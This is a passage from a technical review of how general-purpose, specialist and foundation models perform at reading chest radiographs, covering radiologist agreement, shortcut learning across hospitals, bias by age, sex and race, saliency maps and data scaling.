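Elangovan and colleagues tested this on 500 CheXpert radiographs. Five radiologists had supplied the reference labels for nine findings, and three others had read the same images. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3, Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.1, and grouped the images by how many of the five radiologists agreed. The other three radiologists had a mean accuracy of 95% when all five agreed and 63% when the five split three to two, as the model predicts.

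For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the gap between radiologists and models disappeared on images that divided the radiologists. Where all five radiologists agreed, the other three had an F1 of 0.98, and Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 scored more than 0.22 lower. Where the five split three to two, the other three radiologists' F1 fell to 0.72, while the four models scored about 0.76. An average over all the images would have combined these two results. Elangovan and colleagues mention earlier claims of expert-level performance on CheXpert that were based on such averages, with an F1 of 0.60 for the model and 0.62 for radiologists.

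Not every finding showed a large gap. For lung opacity, with complete agreement, Gemini 3 had an F1 of 0.89 and GPT-5.1 had 0.90.

Sorting by agreement also somewhat favors the human readers. If five radiologists agree about an image, a sixth probably will too, so the images with complete agreement are the easiest for radiologists. The gap on these images is therefore not the average gap over all patients. But their labels are the most reliable, so a model's errors on them are hard to attribute to wrong labels. Rare findings remain a problem even with complete agreement. The radiologists' own F1 for pneumonia and consolidation was below 0.35 because so few images were positive.

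### Possible causes of the gap

Researchers have proposed several reasons why general-purpose models perform worse than radiologists and specialist models. The developers of the closed models don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can only test these explanations indirectly.

#### Too few training examples

General-purpose models may have seen few radiographs with expert descriptions or labels. MedScope shows how strongly a small model depends on such examples. The first stage of training for its first version, MedScope-4B, included only four images with a pneumothorax. Of the roughly 7,000 chest X-ray examples in that stage, 54 included a question about pneumothorax, and the correct answer was "absent" for 80% of those questions. The finished model detected none of the 100 pneumothoraces in the SIIM-ACR test.

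Gurram and colleagues then added radiographs of 150 patients with a pneumothorax and 150 without to each stage. The new version found 53 of the 100 pneumothoraces, with five false alarms on 100 radiographs without one. Adding another 3,000 radiographs from a second collection raised the number found to 69, with seven false alarms. A few hundred suitable examples therefore produced most of the improvement. This supports the explanation, although a much larger model may respond differently, and the first additions came from the same dataset as the test.

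Another result suggests that models can fail to recognize diseases in images even when they have the relevant medical knowledge. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study of chest imaging, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, in which descriptions written by experts raised a model's accuracy from 27% to 76%. Part of this gain may have come from descriptions that nearly gave the diagnosis, but they would have helped much less if the model had lacked the medical knowledge.

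Increasing a model's size may not be enough to improve its performance much. In some of the tests in *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026), GPT-5 was only marginally better than the smaller GPT-5 Mini. On mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), GPT-5 trailed specialist models such as Mammo-CLIP, which classified malignancy with 82.3% accuracy. The specialist models were trained for this task, while GPT-5 was tested zero-shot (without task-specific training or examples), so the comparison partly reflects that difference.

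#### Loss of fine detail

Low resolution doesn't explain most of the missed pneumothoraces, although it can hide thin lines and small nodules. In the 2025 study, the models received images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and still missed at least 64% of large pneumothoraces. Gemini 4 Argon found 30 of 48 pneumothoraces in SIIM-ACR images reduced to 256 pixels wide, about the same share as in the test of 600 radiographs, where images could measure up to 768 pixels on the longer side. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different radiographs. It also provides little evidence about nodules or catheters, for which detail may matter more.

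#### Answering from context

Gurram and colleagues tested whether models infer a finding from the rest of the image. They used software to erase the finding by filling in the marked area to look like the surrounding tissue. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere and left the finding in place. They then measured how much more often a model stopped reporting the finding after the erasure than after the control edit, a difference they call the evidence sensitivity gap. The gap is 0 for a model that ignores the finding and 1 for a perfect reader.

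Across several kinds of medical image, nine general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still reported the finding on 41% to 62% of images from which it had been erased. Their evidence sensitivity gaps, which reflect how much erasing the finding changed their answers, were between 0.27 and 0.47. On a separate set of 36 chest radiographs with a finding, erasing it hardly changed the answers of Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, whose gaps were between 0 and 0.08.

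When the researchers replaced the image with a uniform gray one, none of the nine models reported a finding, and all asked for a better image. The models must therefore have answered "yes" to the erased image because of something in it, such as other signs of illness, and not because of the question alone. The gray-image result differs from the invented findings described by Asadi and colleagues, perhaps because the instructions here explicitly allowed the models to ask for a better image.

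Some of those answers may have been right, because a radiologist who reviewed 29 erased images, including chest radiographs, still saw the finding on 13 of them. Some questions also asked only whether there was an abnormality, and a patient could have another one after the first was erased. On the 20 erased images that a specialist accepted as free of the finding, the nine models still reported it 43% of the time on average.

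Answering from context can't fully explain the models' errors, because the errors differ between findings. The models reported too many of the erased findings but too few pneumothoraces. If context does shape their answers, it must lead them to report some findings and not others.

#### No calibrated threshold

High specificity with low sensitivity could simply mean that a model sets its threshold too high. The results from November 2026 allow a rough check. If a model's internal scores for images with and without a pneumothorax follow two normal distributions of equal width, then

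$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{sensitivity}) + \Phi^{-1}(\text{specificity})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives about 0.87 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.82 for Gemini 4 Argon, 0.68 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.92 for MedScope-4B-N.

On this estimate, GPT-6 Astra distinguishes X-rays with a pneumothorax from those without one at least as well as Gemini 4 Argon, but it misses more pneumothoraces because its threshold for reporting them is higher. Lowering the threshold could correct this. A lower threshold could not make Claude Opus 5.5 equal to GPT-6 Astra, because Claude both found fewer pneumothoraces and raised more false alarms.

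To set a better threshold, a hospital needs scores it can interpret. Erickson and Salehi (2026), in *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models*, tested five open models at the Mayo Clinic on seven radiology tasks, including the position of lines and tubes on 500 chest radiographs. Two of the models have a dedicated component that returns a probability, and the researchers read probabilities from the first output token of the other three. The dedicated component improved calibration on chest radiographs and CT, but Erickson and Salehi conclude that hospitals need to calibrate the probabilities of all such models on local data before using them for decisions.

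#### Missing clinical information

Most tests of general-purpose models don't include the clinical indication or earlier images. This can't explain the gap on RadLE, whose organizers chose only cases that could be diagnosed from the image alone, but it may matter more for routine reports.

#### Prompts

Changing prompts or settings has helped little in direct tests. Datta and colleagues found minimal differences between low, medium and high reasoning effort for GPT-5 on RadLE. Gurram and colleagues tested Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on 150 cases. They tried warning the models to be careful, showing them worked examples, setting the reasoning effort or image resolution to its maximum, and using a simpler prompt that offered no tools. In every condition, the models still reported 37% to 66% of the erased findings.

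The prompt may still affect sensitivity. The 2025 pneumothorax study required the answer to be a single character, 1 or 0, with no description or expression of doubt. An earlier test of ChatGPT on 200 patients, cited in that study, found a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 89%, far better than any result in the 2025 study. The prompt, the selection of patients and the model version could each have contributed to the difference.

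### Specialization alone is not enough

Medical training doesn't guarantee that a model recognizes a given finding. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test on 432 ChestX-ray14 images labeled as showing a pneumothorax. Neither the medical model HuatuoGPT-7B nor the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-7B called any of them positive. In one example, two other medical models, MedGemma-4B and Lingshu-7B, identified the pneumothorax and described the edge of the collapsed lung. HuatuoGPT-7B described well-expanded lungs on the same image and ruled out a shift of the structures between them, which shows that a fluent, anatomically detailed answer can still miss the finding.

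Medical models also did poorly in broader tests. Gurram and colleagues tested models on images from several fields of medicine. On the images with a finding, MedGemma 1.5 4B answered correctly 67% of the time, compared with 76% for Qwen3.5-4B, a general-purpose model of similar size. On chest radiographs, the larger general-purpose model Gemma-4-26B narrowly beat MedGemma 1.5 4B in the image-swapping test of Lotfinia and colleagues. In RadLE 2.0, medical models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with high confidence.

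Other results are more favorable to specialization. According to Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), versions 1 and 1.5 of the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma had much higher F1 scores than Gemini 3.0 Flash at detecting findings on chest CT scans from CT-RATE, a dataset they were not trained on. However, this result concerns CT rather than radiographs. Specialization also had a drawback, since version 1.5 did worse than version 1 on general, non-medical benchmarks.

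The strongest claim for a specialist model comes from its developer, Harrison.ai. In its *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, the company reports that its model was the only system tested that reached the pass mark in a simulated FRCR, the British qualifying examination for radiologists. The company also reports that the model had the best result on its main clinical score for public chest X-ray reports. Harrison.ai ran the comparison itself, partly on internal datasets. An examination also differs from routine hospital work, where most findings are common and many images are normal.

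Whether specialization helps seems to depend on how closely the training matches the task. In September 2026, Corbière and colleagues compared ten models at writing chest X-ray reports, and those built for chest radiographs did best. MedGemma 27B, a broader medical model, came last on both IU-Xray and MIMIC-CXR because its chat-style answers contained many hedged findings that the radiologists' reports did not support. EVLF-FM, another medical model, was trained to classify images, answer questions and locate findings, but not to write reports. It wrote only one or two sentences per image and did not beat the fixed normal report on any of the three datasets.

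## Performance at new hospitals and in different patients

Hospitals differ in several ways at once, so when a model does worse at a new one, researchers can rarely trace the drop to a single cause. A model's score can also drop within one hospital when the patients change, for example from adults to children.

### What changes between hospitals

Most of the examples below come from two studies. The first is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which compared 158,323 radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The second is *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026), which trained two networks on the NIH's ChestX-ray14 and tested them on images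 from Stanford (CheXpert) and Hanoi (VinDr-CXR).

| What changes | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner and processing | Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency images had inverted grays | The same lung looks different to the model |
| View and position | 84% of the Stanford images with a recorded view were AP, while all the Hanoi images were PA | The heart looks larger on AP images |
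| Prevalence | 34.2% of Mount Sinai images and 1.0% of Indiana images had a pneumonia label | The same alarm is more or less likely to be right |
| Patient mix | Most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines on the wards, while all the Indiana images came from outpatients | Sicker patients have more tubes and more diseases at once |
| Labelling rules | Software at Mount Sinai counted pneumonia as present if the report mentioned it as a possibility | The same image can be positive at one hospital and negative at another |
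| Reporting style | Some radiologists mention a possible pneumonia more readily than others | Report-derived labels differ although the images don't |

A change in labelling rules or reporting style can lower a model's score even if the model detects the same findings as before. The other changes affect the patients or the images.

Statisticians describe the data from a hospital as a joint distribution of images x and labels y, which splits into two parts:

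$$P(x, y) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

P(y) is the prevalence, and P(x | y) describes how images look in patients with and without the disease. If only the prevalence changes, the model's sensitivity, specificity and AUROC stay the same. A new scanner, or patients with milder disease, changes P(x | y) and can alter all three.

### Prevalence and the meaning of an alarm

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90% for some disease. At a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease, 1,000 radiographs include 100 positive ones. The model finds 90 of these and raises 90 false alarms on the other 900, so half of its alarms are correct. At a clinic where 1% have the disease, it finds 9 of 10 and raises 99 false alarms on the other 990. Only 9 of its 108 alarms, about 8%, are correct. In general, with prevalence π:

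$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \pi)}$$

The AUROC is the same at both places. The specificity would have to rise to about 99.1% for half the alarms at the clinic to be correct. A negative result is more reassuring at the clinic, though, because the model misses 1 patient among 892 negative results there, compared with 10 among 820 at the hospital.

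Zech and colleagues found an even larger contrast in real data. They trained a network on NIH radiographs and set its threshold at each site to catch about 95% of the images labelled with pneumonia. Its AUROC was lower at Mount Sinai than at the NIH (0.695 against 0.750), yet 40% of the images it flagged at Mount Sinai were labelled with pneumonia, compared with 1.5% at the NIH.

Hospitals usually receive a model with a fixed threshold, which may not suit them. Chapagai and colleagues chose thresholds on NIH data and used the same ones at the other sites. At Stanford, the sensitivity of one of their networks, DenseNet-121, for edema fell from 42.4% to 0.8% (one of 121 cases). Its AUROC for edema was still 0.83, so it usually scored images with edema above images without it. But it gave the Stanford images lower scores overall, and nearly all the edema cases fell below the threshold. Sensitivity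 for other findings rose, so each hospital would see a different mix of errors.

The threshold can also be too low, which causes false alarms. In the cross-dataset tests of *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), models typically kept a high sensitivity but lost specificity. A hospital therefore can't predict from an AUROC whether a new model will miss patients or raise too many false alarms.

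External scores can also be higher than internal ones. DenseNet-121's mean AUROC across ten findings was 0.829 at the NIH and 0.893 in Hanoi. Radiologists labeled the Hanoi images, while software labeled the NIH images, so the higher score probably reflects better labels more than better detection.

### How models learned to recognize the hospital

Zech and colleagues ran the classic experiment on shortcut learning across hospitals. They trained versions of CheXNet, an early pneumonia detector, on images from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and used images from Indiana for external validation. The table gives the AUROC for pneumonia.

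| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| No images, only each hospital's pneumonia rate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.861 | – |

The network trained on both hospitals was no better than the single-hospital networks within either hospital, although it had a high AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled test set. Pooling raised the score because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai. Roughly nine in ten of the positive images came from Mount Sinai and four in five of the negative ones from the NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image therefore has an AUROC of 0.861 without using any information about the lungs.

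A network can easily learn this rule. Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One strong clue was the metal token that technologists place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. The token wasn't necessary, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's wards from its emergency department without error.

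To show that differences in prevalence encourage this shortcut, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between Mount Sinai and the NIH. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall prevalence of 5%. When prevalence was equal at both hospitals, the AUROC was 0.739 on the pooled test set and 0.732 in Indiana. When prevalence was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on the pooled set and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there had pneumonia, but the same pattern appeared when the NIH had the higher prevalence.

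#### COVID-19

The problem was extreme in early COVID-19 research. Few radiographs of patients with the disease were available, so in early 2020 researchers took positive images from one source and negative images from another. Any difference between the sources therefore also distinguished patients with COVID-19 from those without it. Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers who investigated this, told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that combining sources this way lets a system learn to recognize datasets instead of disease.

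In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a system for detecting COVID-19 on chest radiographs. They took 408 positive images from an online collection, mostly drawn from figures in scientific articles, and negative images from ChestX-ray14. The network did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on images from Spain. A network trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on outside data, even though its positive and negative cases came from the same region.

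The researchers tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks transferred no better. The drop also remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so it didn't come from patients who had the infection but normal-looking lungs.

They then edited images to find out which cues the network used. In one test, they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the odds, because the positive images in the training data tended to show them there.

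A good score in external validation doesn't prove that a model detects the disease itself, because some shortcuts also work at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognize a patient's sex and the type of view at new hospitals. If a disease is more common in men at both hospitals, a model that partly relies on sex to predict it will still score higher at the second hospital because of that shortcut.

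Data collection can reduce the problem. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that search for particular shortcuts in COVID-19 datasets. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated. Such networks can detect only the kinds of shortcut they were trained to detect.

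### What foundation models changed

Foundation models are trained on far more images than these early networks were, which could make their features less dependent on any one hospital. But the pretraining data may also contain shortcuts, and developers usually adapt the model with labelled images in which a tube or a marker can still predict the label.

In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), all the models except CXR-CLIP detected pneumothorax better when the image showed a chest drain. Their adjusted AUPRC was 0.09 to 0.30 higher on those images. Earlier networks had shown the same pattern. All the models were miscalibrated.

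Retraining only the last layer may not remove such shortcuts. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites experiments in which cues spread across the whole image, such as uniform noise, appeared in a network's early layers, while local cues, such as a colored square, appeared in later ones.

#### The multinational benchmark

*Benchmarking Chest X-ray Diagnosis Models Across Multinational Datasets* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared five foundation models with three conventional networks on six public datasets and three private datasets from China. The public datasets were CheXpert, PadChest, VinDr-CXR, the Indiana collection, a set of NIH and other US images with labels checked by radiologists, and a set of COVID-19 images from three countries. Together, the public datasets covered 37 findings, and the private ones covered pneumothorax,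 pneumonia, pleural effusion and fracture.

| Model | Type | Public findings scored | Mean AUROC, public | Mean AUROC, 11 shared findings | Mean AUROC, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAVL | Foundation | 24 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| MedKLIP | Foundation | 24 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| BioViL-T | Foundation | 37 | 0.66 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.72 |
| CheXzero | Foundation | 37 | 0.65 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.77 |
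| PsPG | Foundation | 37 | 0.65–0.66 or 0.52 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.64 |
| DenseNet | Conventional | 17 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| ResNet | Conventional | 17 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| X-Raydar | Conventional | 16 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

MAVL did best overall. It ranked first on 14 of the 37 findings in the public data and three of the four in the private data, with mean AUPRCs of 0.32 and 0.89, respectively.

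The public averages are hard to compare because they cover different findings. DenseNet and MAVL both averaged 0.82, but DenseNet's average covers 17 findings and MAVL's covers 24. The averages for BioViL-T, CheXzero and PsPG also include rare or ambiguous findings, such as a flattened diaphragm, that MAVL could not detect. A fairer comparison uses only the 11 findings that all eight models could detect, and MAVL scored highest on seven of them.

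Xu and colleagues conclude that foundation models outperform conventional networks, but the scores support this only for MAVL and MedKLIP, which both learned from structured descriptions of diseases. The other three foundation models scored below the conventional networks, DenseNet and ResNet, on the shared findings. DenseNet and ResNet had learned from labels for the findings, while CheXzero and BioViL-T worked zero-shot, so how a model learned may matter more than whether it is a foundation model.

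Several of the public tests were also not external. The paper lists CheXpert and PadChest as training data for MAVL, DenseNet and ResNet, and Xu and colleagues tested on all of PadChest. The Chinese data provides better evidence of transfer. MedKLIP, whose only listed training data is MIMIC-CXR from Boston, scored 0.94 on it.

MAVL's higher score in China doesn't show that it works better there than in the United States or Spain. The private tests covered only four findings, and some of the images were easier to tell apart than those in an ordinary hospital. For example, the pneumothorax test had 69 images with a pneumothorax, 89 with a fracture and 916 normal ones, so it included few of the other diseases that might lead a model to misread an image.

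The public tests had label problems too. For edema, Xu and colleagues counted any COVID-19 image with a nonzero mRALE score as positive. This score measures how much of the lungs looks opaque, but in COVID-19 patients the opacity can come from pneumonia rather than edema.

X-Raydar's AUROC of 0.36 is worse than chance, and reversing the model's scores would raise it to 0.64. Xu and colleagues attribute the result to training on British data alone, but poor transfer would normally bring the AUROC close to 0.5. A technical error, such as inverted grayscale values or mismatched labels, seems at least as likely, and the paper reports no test that would rule this out.

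### Children

Xu and colleagues also tested pneumonia detection on 371 radiographs of children from Nanjing. The eight models' mean AUROC was 0.57. For adults, the paper reports a mean of 0.88 in the abstract but 0.81 in the text. The figure in the text is probably right, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference between adults and children (0.034 to 0.462) is centered on about 0.25, close to the 0.24 gap between 0.81 and 0.57.

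The drop varied widely between models. MAVL fell from 0.95 to 0.81 and CheXzero from 0.79 to 0.53, while ResNet fell only from 0.95 to 0.91 and did best in children. The average drop is very uncertain because it comes from one small dataset and eight models, one of which may not have worked properly.

*From Adults to Children* reaches a similar conclusion through a more systematic comparison. It adapts six foundation models and two conventional networks on adult images from VinDr-CXR, then tests them on a Vietnamese dataset of children's radiographs. The models had to recognize lung tumors, pneumonia, tuberculosis, other diseases and normal images. The table shows the mean AUROC for six of the eight models, with the encoder frozen and with the whole network fine-tuned.

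| Model | Adults, frozen | Children, frozen | Adults, fine-tuned | Children, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| MedCLIP | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| DINOv2 (general) | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| BioViL-T | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| DenseNet-121 (conventional) | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.66 |

Every model did worse in children, by at least 10 percentage points. Adult scores poorly predicted the size of the drop. With frozen encoders, BiomedCLIP and BioViL-T differed by about five points in adults but by 36 points in children. RAD-DINO had a smaller drop than DINOv2, which has the same architecture and size. This is consistent with the idea that pretraining on radiographs helps, though the two models also differ in other parts of their training.

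Fine-tuning on adult images raised the average score in children from 0.61 to 0.69, but it made MedCLIP and BiomedCLIP worse. This may be because fine-tuning replaced general features with ones that suit adults.

Age may not explain the whole drop, because the adult and child images come from different datasets. One radiologist labelled each child's image, while five agreed on the labels for each adult test image. "Other diseases" probably also means something different in children, and some diseases had few positive cases.

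### Sex, age and race

A model with a good average score may still miss more disease in some groups of adults. Underdiagnosis here means that a model reports no finding for a patient who has one. In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported that chest X-ray classifiers underdiagnosed under-served patient groups. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied that biases in the datasets complicate such studies. For example, if labels are wrong more often in one group, a model will appear to make more errors in that group even if it reads all the images equally well.

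*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examined a proprietary foundation model trained on more than 800,000 radiographs, over 700,000 of them from India. The developers let outsiders obtain the model's features but not change its encoder. Glocker and colleagues trained three classifiers on the model's features for CheXpert images and compared them with a DenseNet-121, which researchers could train in full. They resampled the test set so that racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease rates.

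The foundation model's main features differed more between groups than DenseNet-121's did, with significant differences in ten of 12 comparisons by sex or race, against four of 12. The classifiers' Youden index was also lower than the average over all groups, by 6.8% to 7.8% for women on the label "no finding" and by 10.7% to 11.6% for Black patients on pleural effusion.

These results don't show that foundation models in general are more biased than conventional ones. The study tested only one foundation model. Its encoder stayed frozen, while DenseNet-121 was fully adapted to Stanford's images. The foundation model also performed worse overall.

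#### One threshold for everyone

Some differences between groups can arise from the threshold alone. Suppose a model's scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. In group A, healthy patients average 0 and sick patients 2. In group B, every score is 0.5 lower. The AUROC is 0.92 in both groups, but a shared threshold of 1 produces different errors:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
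| Sensitivity | 84% | 69% |
| Specificity | 84% | 93% |
| Youden index | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The model ranks patients equally well in both groups but misses about twice as many sick patients in group B. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) attributes such differences to using the same decision threshold for both groups. A shared threshold can't fully explain Glocker and colleagues' results, because they also found larger differences between groups in AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

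#### Does encoding sex or race cause unequal errors?

Many encoders retain information about patients that is unrelated to the diagnosis. RAD-DINO's features, for instance, reveal a patient's sex almost perfectly. Glocker and colleagues argue that if features separate patients by group, a classifier trained on those features is likely to learn different rules for each group, though they acknowledge that encoding such information isn't necessarily harmful.

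In *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), the traits that were easier to predict from the model's features had smaller performance gaps between groups. A classifier could predict sex from these features with an AUROC of 0.93, age with 0.82 and race with 0.77, while the differences in AUPRC between groups were 1.6 points for sex, 4.1 for age and 8.7 for race. This pattern doesn't fit a simple causal link in which encoding a trait more clearly leads to a larger gap. AUPRC also depends on how common a disease is, so some of the gap by race could reflect different disease rates.

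Editing radiographs to hide demographic cues tests more directly whether those cues cause the gaps in performance between groups of patients. *Hybrid Vision Transformer-GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) describes software that does this. It narrowed the AUROC gap between the sexes only from 0.031 to 0.026 and left the gap by age unchanged. Either the cues caused little of the difference, or the software didn't remove enough of them.

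How an image is taken may also link race to a model's errors. Lotter reported that acquisition parameters influence how well a model recognizes race, and that correcting for them reduces underdiagnosis bias. If one group has more bedside AP images, for example, a model could perform differently on that group because of the view. The evidence so far suggests that encoded traits are a reason to check a model for unequal errors, but not proof that it makes them.

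#### Vision-language models

Models that also process text can respond to a patient's demographic group without detecting it in the image. *Hearsay* (2026) reports that when vision-language models were given a patient description but no image, their invented diagnoses varied with the demographic details in the text. Removing demographic cues from radiographs wouldn't prevent this, because the variation came from the text.

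*FairLLaVA* (2026) shows examples in which LLaVA-Rad, a report-writing model, described a condition in a patient from one group but omitted it for a patient from another. These examples can't establish why the model omitted the condition, because the two patients' radiographs also differ in other ways.

Larger, balanced tests are more informative. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* used 6,048 ChestX-ray14 images, 72 for each combination of sex, age band (three), finding (seven), and presence or absence of the finding. Differences in disease rates therefore can't explain a performance gap between groups in that test, but label errors could.

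### Can saliency maps reveal errors?

A saliency map is a heatmap of the parts of an image that most influenced a model's answer. Some developers display one beside each result so that a radiologist can notice if the model relied on the wrong area. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether these maps could warn of individual errors at a new hospital. Their two networks, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, each made 303,768 yes-or-no decisions about 12 findings at the three sites. Between 47% and 66% of the positive results were false alarms, so a reliable warning would have been useful.

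The maps often pointed to the wrong place. On 520 findings from Stanford, the peak of the map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined 57.5% of the time for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for the vision transformer. Points marked by other radiologists fell inside the area 88.8% of the time.

To measure how plausible a map was, the researchers calculated its anatomical enrichment:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map's weight inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

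If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the map's weight, E is 1.5. If the weight is spread evenly over the whole image, E is 1.

Enrichment barely separated correct alarms from false ones. For DenseNet-121, its AUROC was 0.48 at the NIH, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. The model's confidence, measured as the distance of its score from the threshold, separated them better at every site, with AUROCs of 0.65, 0.61 and 0.69.

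The researchers built an error detector from confidence measures using NIH data, then added enrichment. This never raised the detector's AUROC by a meaningful amount, and in Hanoi it lowered it by 0.023 for DenseNet-121. Given the same confidence, alarms with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be false at the NIH. In Hanoi they were more likely to be correct, the reverse of the relationship the detector had learned.

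The maps are unlikely to help much for DenseNet-121, because the values in the full map add up to a multiple of the model's score, apart from a constant. The map shows where the evidence behind the score lies but provides no independent check on it. A confident false alarm, like a correct one, comes from strong apparent evidence in the chest.

Confidence helped modestly in identifying false alarms, and more than enrichment did. Keeping only the more confident half of DenseNet-121's alarms in Hanoi reduced the share that were false from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50.3%.

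Saliency maps may still help developers look for shortcuts across a whole dataset. DeGrave and colleagues used them to identify the left-right markers as a possible cue, then edited the images to confirm it. Chapagai and colleagues found no evidence that a plausible heatmap indicates a correct result, but they did not test foundation models or how radiologists would use the maps.

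## Training on more hospitals and on local data

When a model performs worse at a new hospital, developers can train it on more images, on images from more hospitals, or on images from the new hospital. In the experiments so far, adding images from one institution raised average scores very slowly. Adding hospitals usually improved results at hospitals outside the training data, but it could also teach a model to recognize which hospital an image came from. Local images improved results most reliably, though mainly at the hospital that supplied them. Changing the network's design looks less promising, since *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* attributes the drop in performance mostly to differences between datasets.

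### More images from one institution

In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025), Ilse, Sharma and colleagues from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic in the United States continued pretraining two public encoders on the clinic's chest radiographs. One encoder, RAD-DINO, learns from images alone. They trained the other, MedImageInsight, once on images with reports and once on images with reports and labels for the tubes in each image. GPT-4o extracted these labels from the reports.

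The training sets contained 30,000, 50,000, 100,000, 1 million and 3.5 million images, and each larger set included the smaller ones. At every size, the researchers trained both encoders on the same hardware for about the same time. They then froze each encoder and trained a classifier on its features to predict 19 findings and "no finding".

They described the results with a power law:

$$f(x) = \alpha x^k$$

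Here x is the number of images used for further pretraining, f(x) is the mean AUPRC, and α and k are constants fitted to the results. The exponent k was 0.012 for MedImageInsight and 0.004 for RAD-DINO. Using ten times as many images therefore multiplies MedImageInsight's AUPRC by 10^0.012, or 1.028, a gain of 2.8%. For RAD-DINO the gain is 0.9%. An AUPRC of 0.500 would rise to 0.514 for MedImageInsight and to 0.505 for RAD-DINO.

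Raising MedImageInsight's AUPRC by 10% would require about 2,800 times as many images (1.1 to the power of 1/0.012), increasing the total from 3.5 million to roughly 10 billion. Ilse and colleagues also estimate that improving average performance may require billions of images, and they recommend concentrating on rare or poorly detected findings instead.

Longer training on fewer images might have produced part of these small gains. MedImageInsight went through every set 15 times, so training took 20 minutes on 30,000 images and almost 41 hours on 3.5 million.

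Some individual tasks also improved by more than the average. The table compares the public encoders with the versions trained on all 3.5 million images. Scores are AUPRC in percent unless the row is marked otherwise.

| Test | MedImageInsight, public | With Mayo reports | With reports and tube labels | RAD-DINO, public | With Mayo images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo, mean of 20 finding tasks | 50.3 | 52.8 | 52.7 | 49.6 | 50.4 |
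| Mayo, rib fracture | 45.1 | 51.8 | 51.4 | 42.8 | 46.1 |
| Mayo, pneumothorax | 76.8 | 81.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 | 77.8 |
| Mayo, drain behind the breastbone | 83.1 | 85.9 | 86.7 | 82.8 | 86.2 |
| Mayo, misplaced tubes in written reports (F1) | 29.8 | 33.2 | 37.2 | 30.2 | 41.3 |
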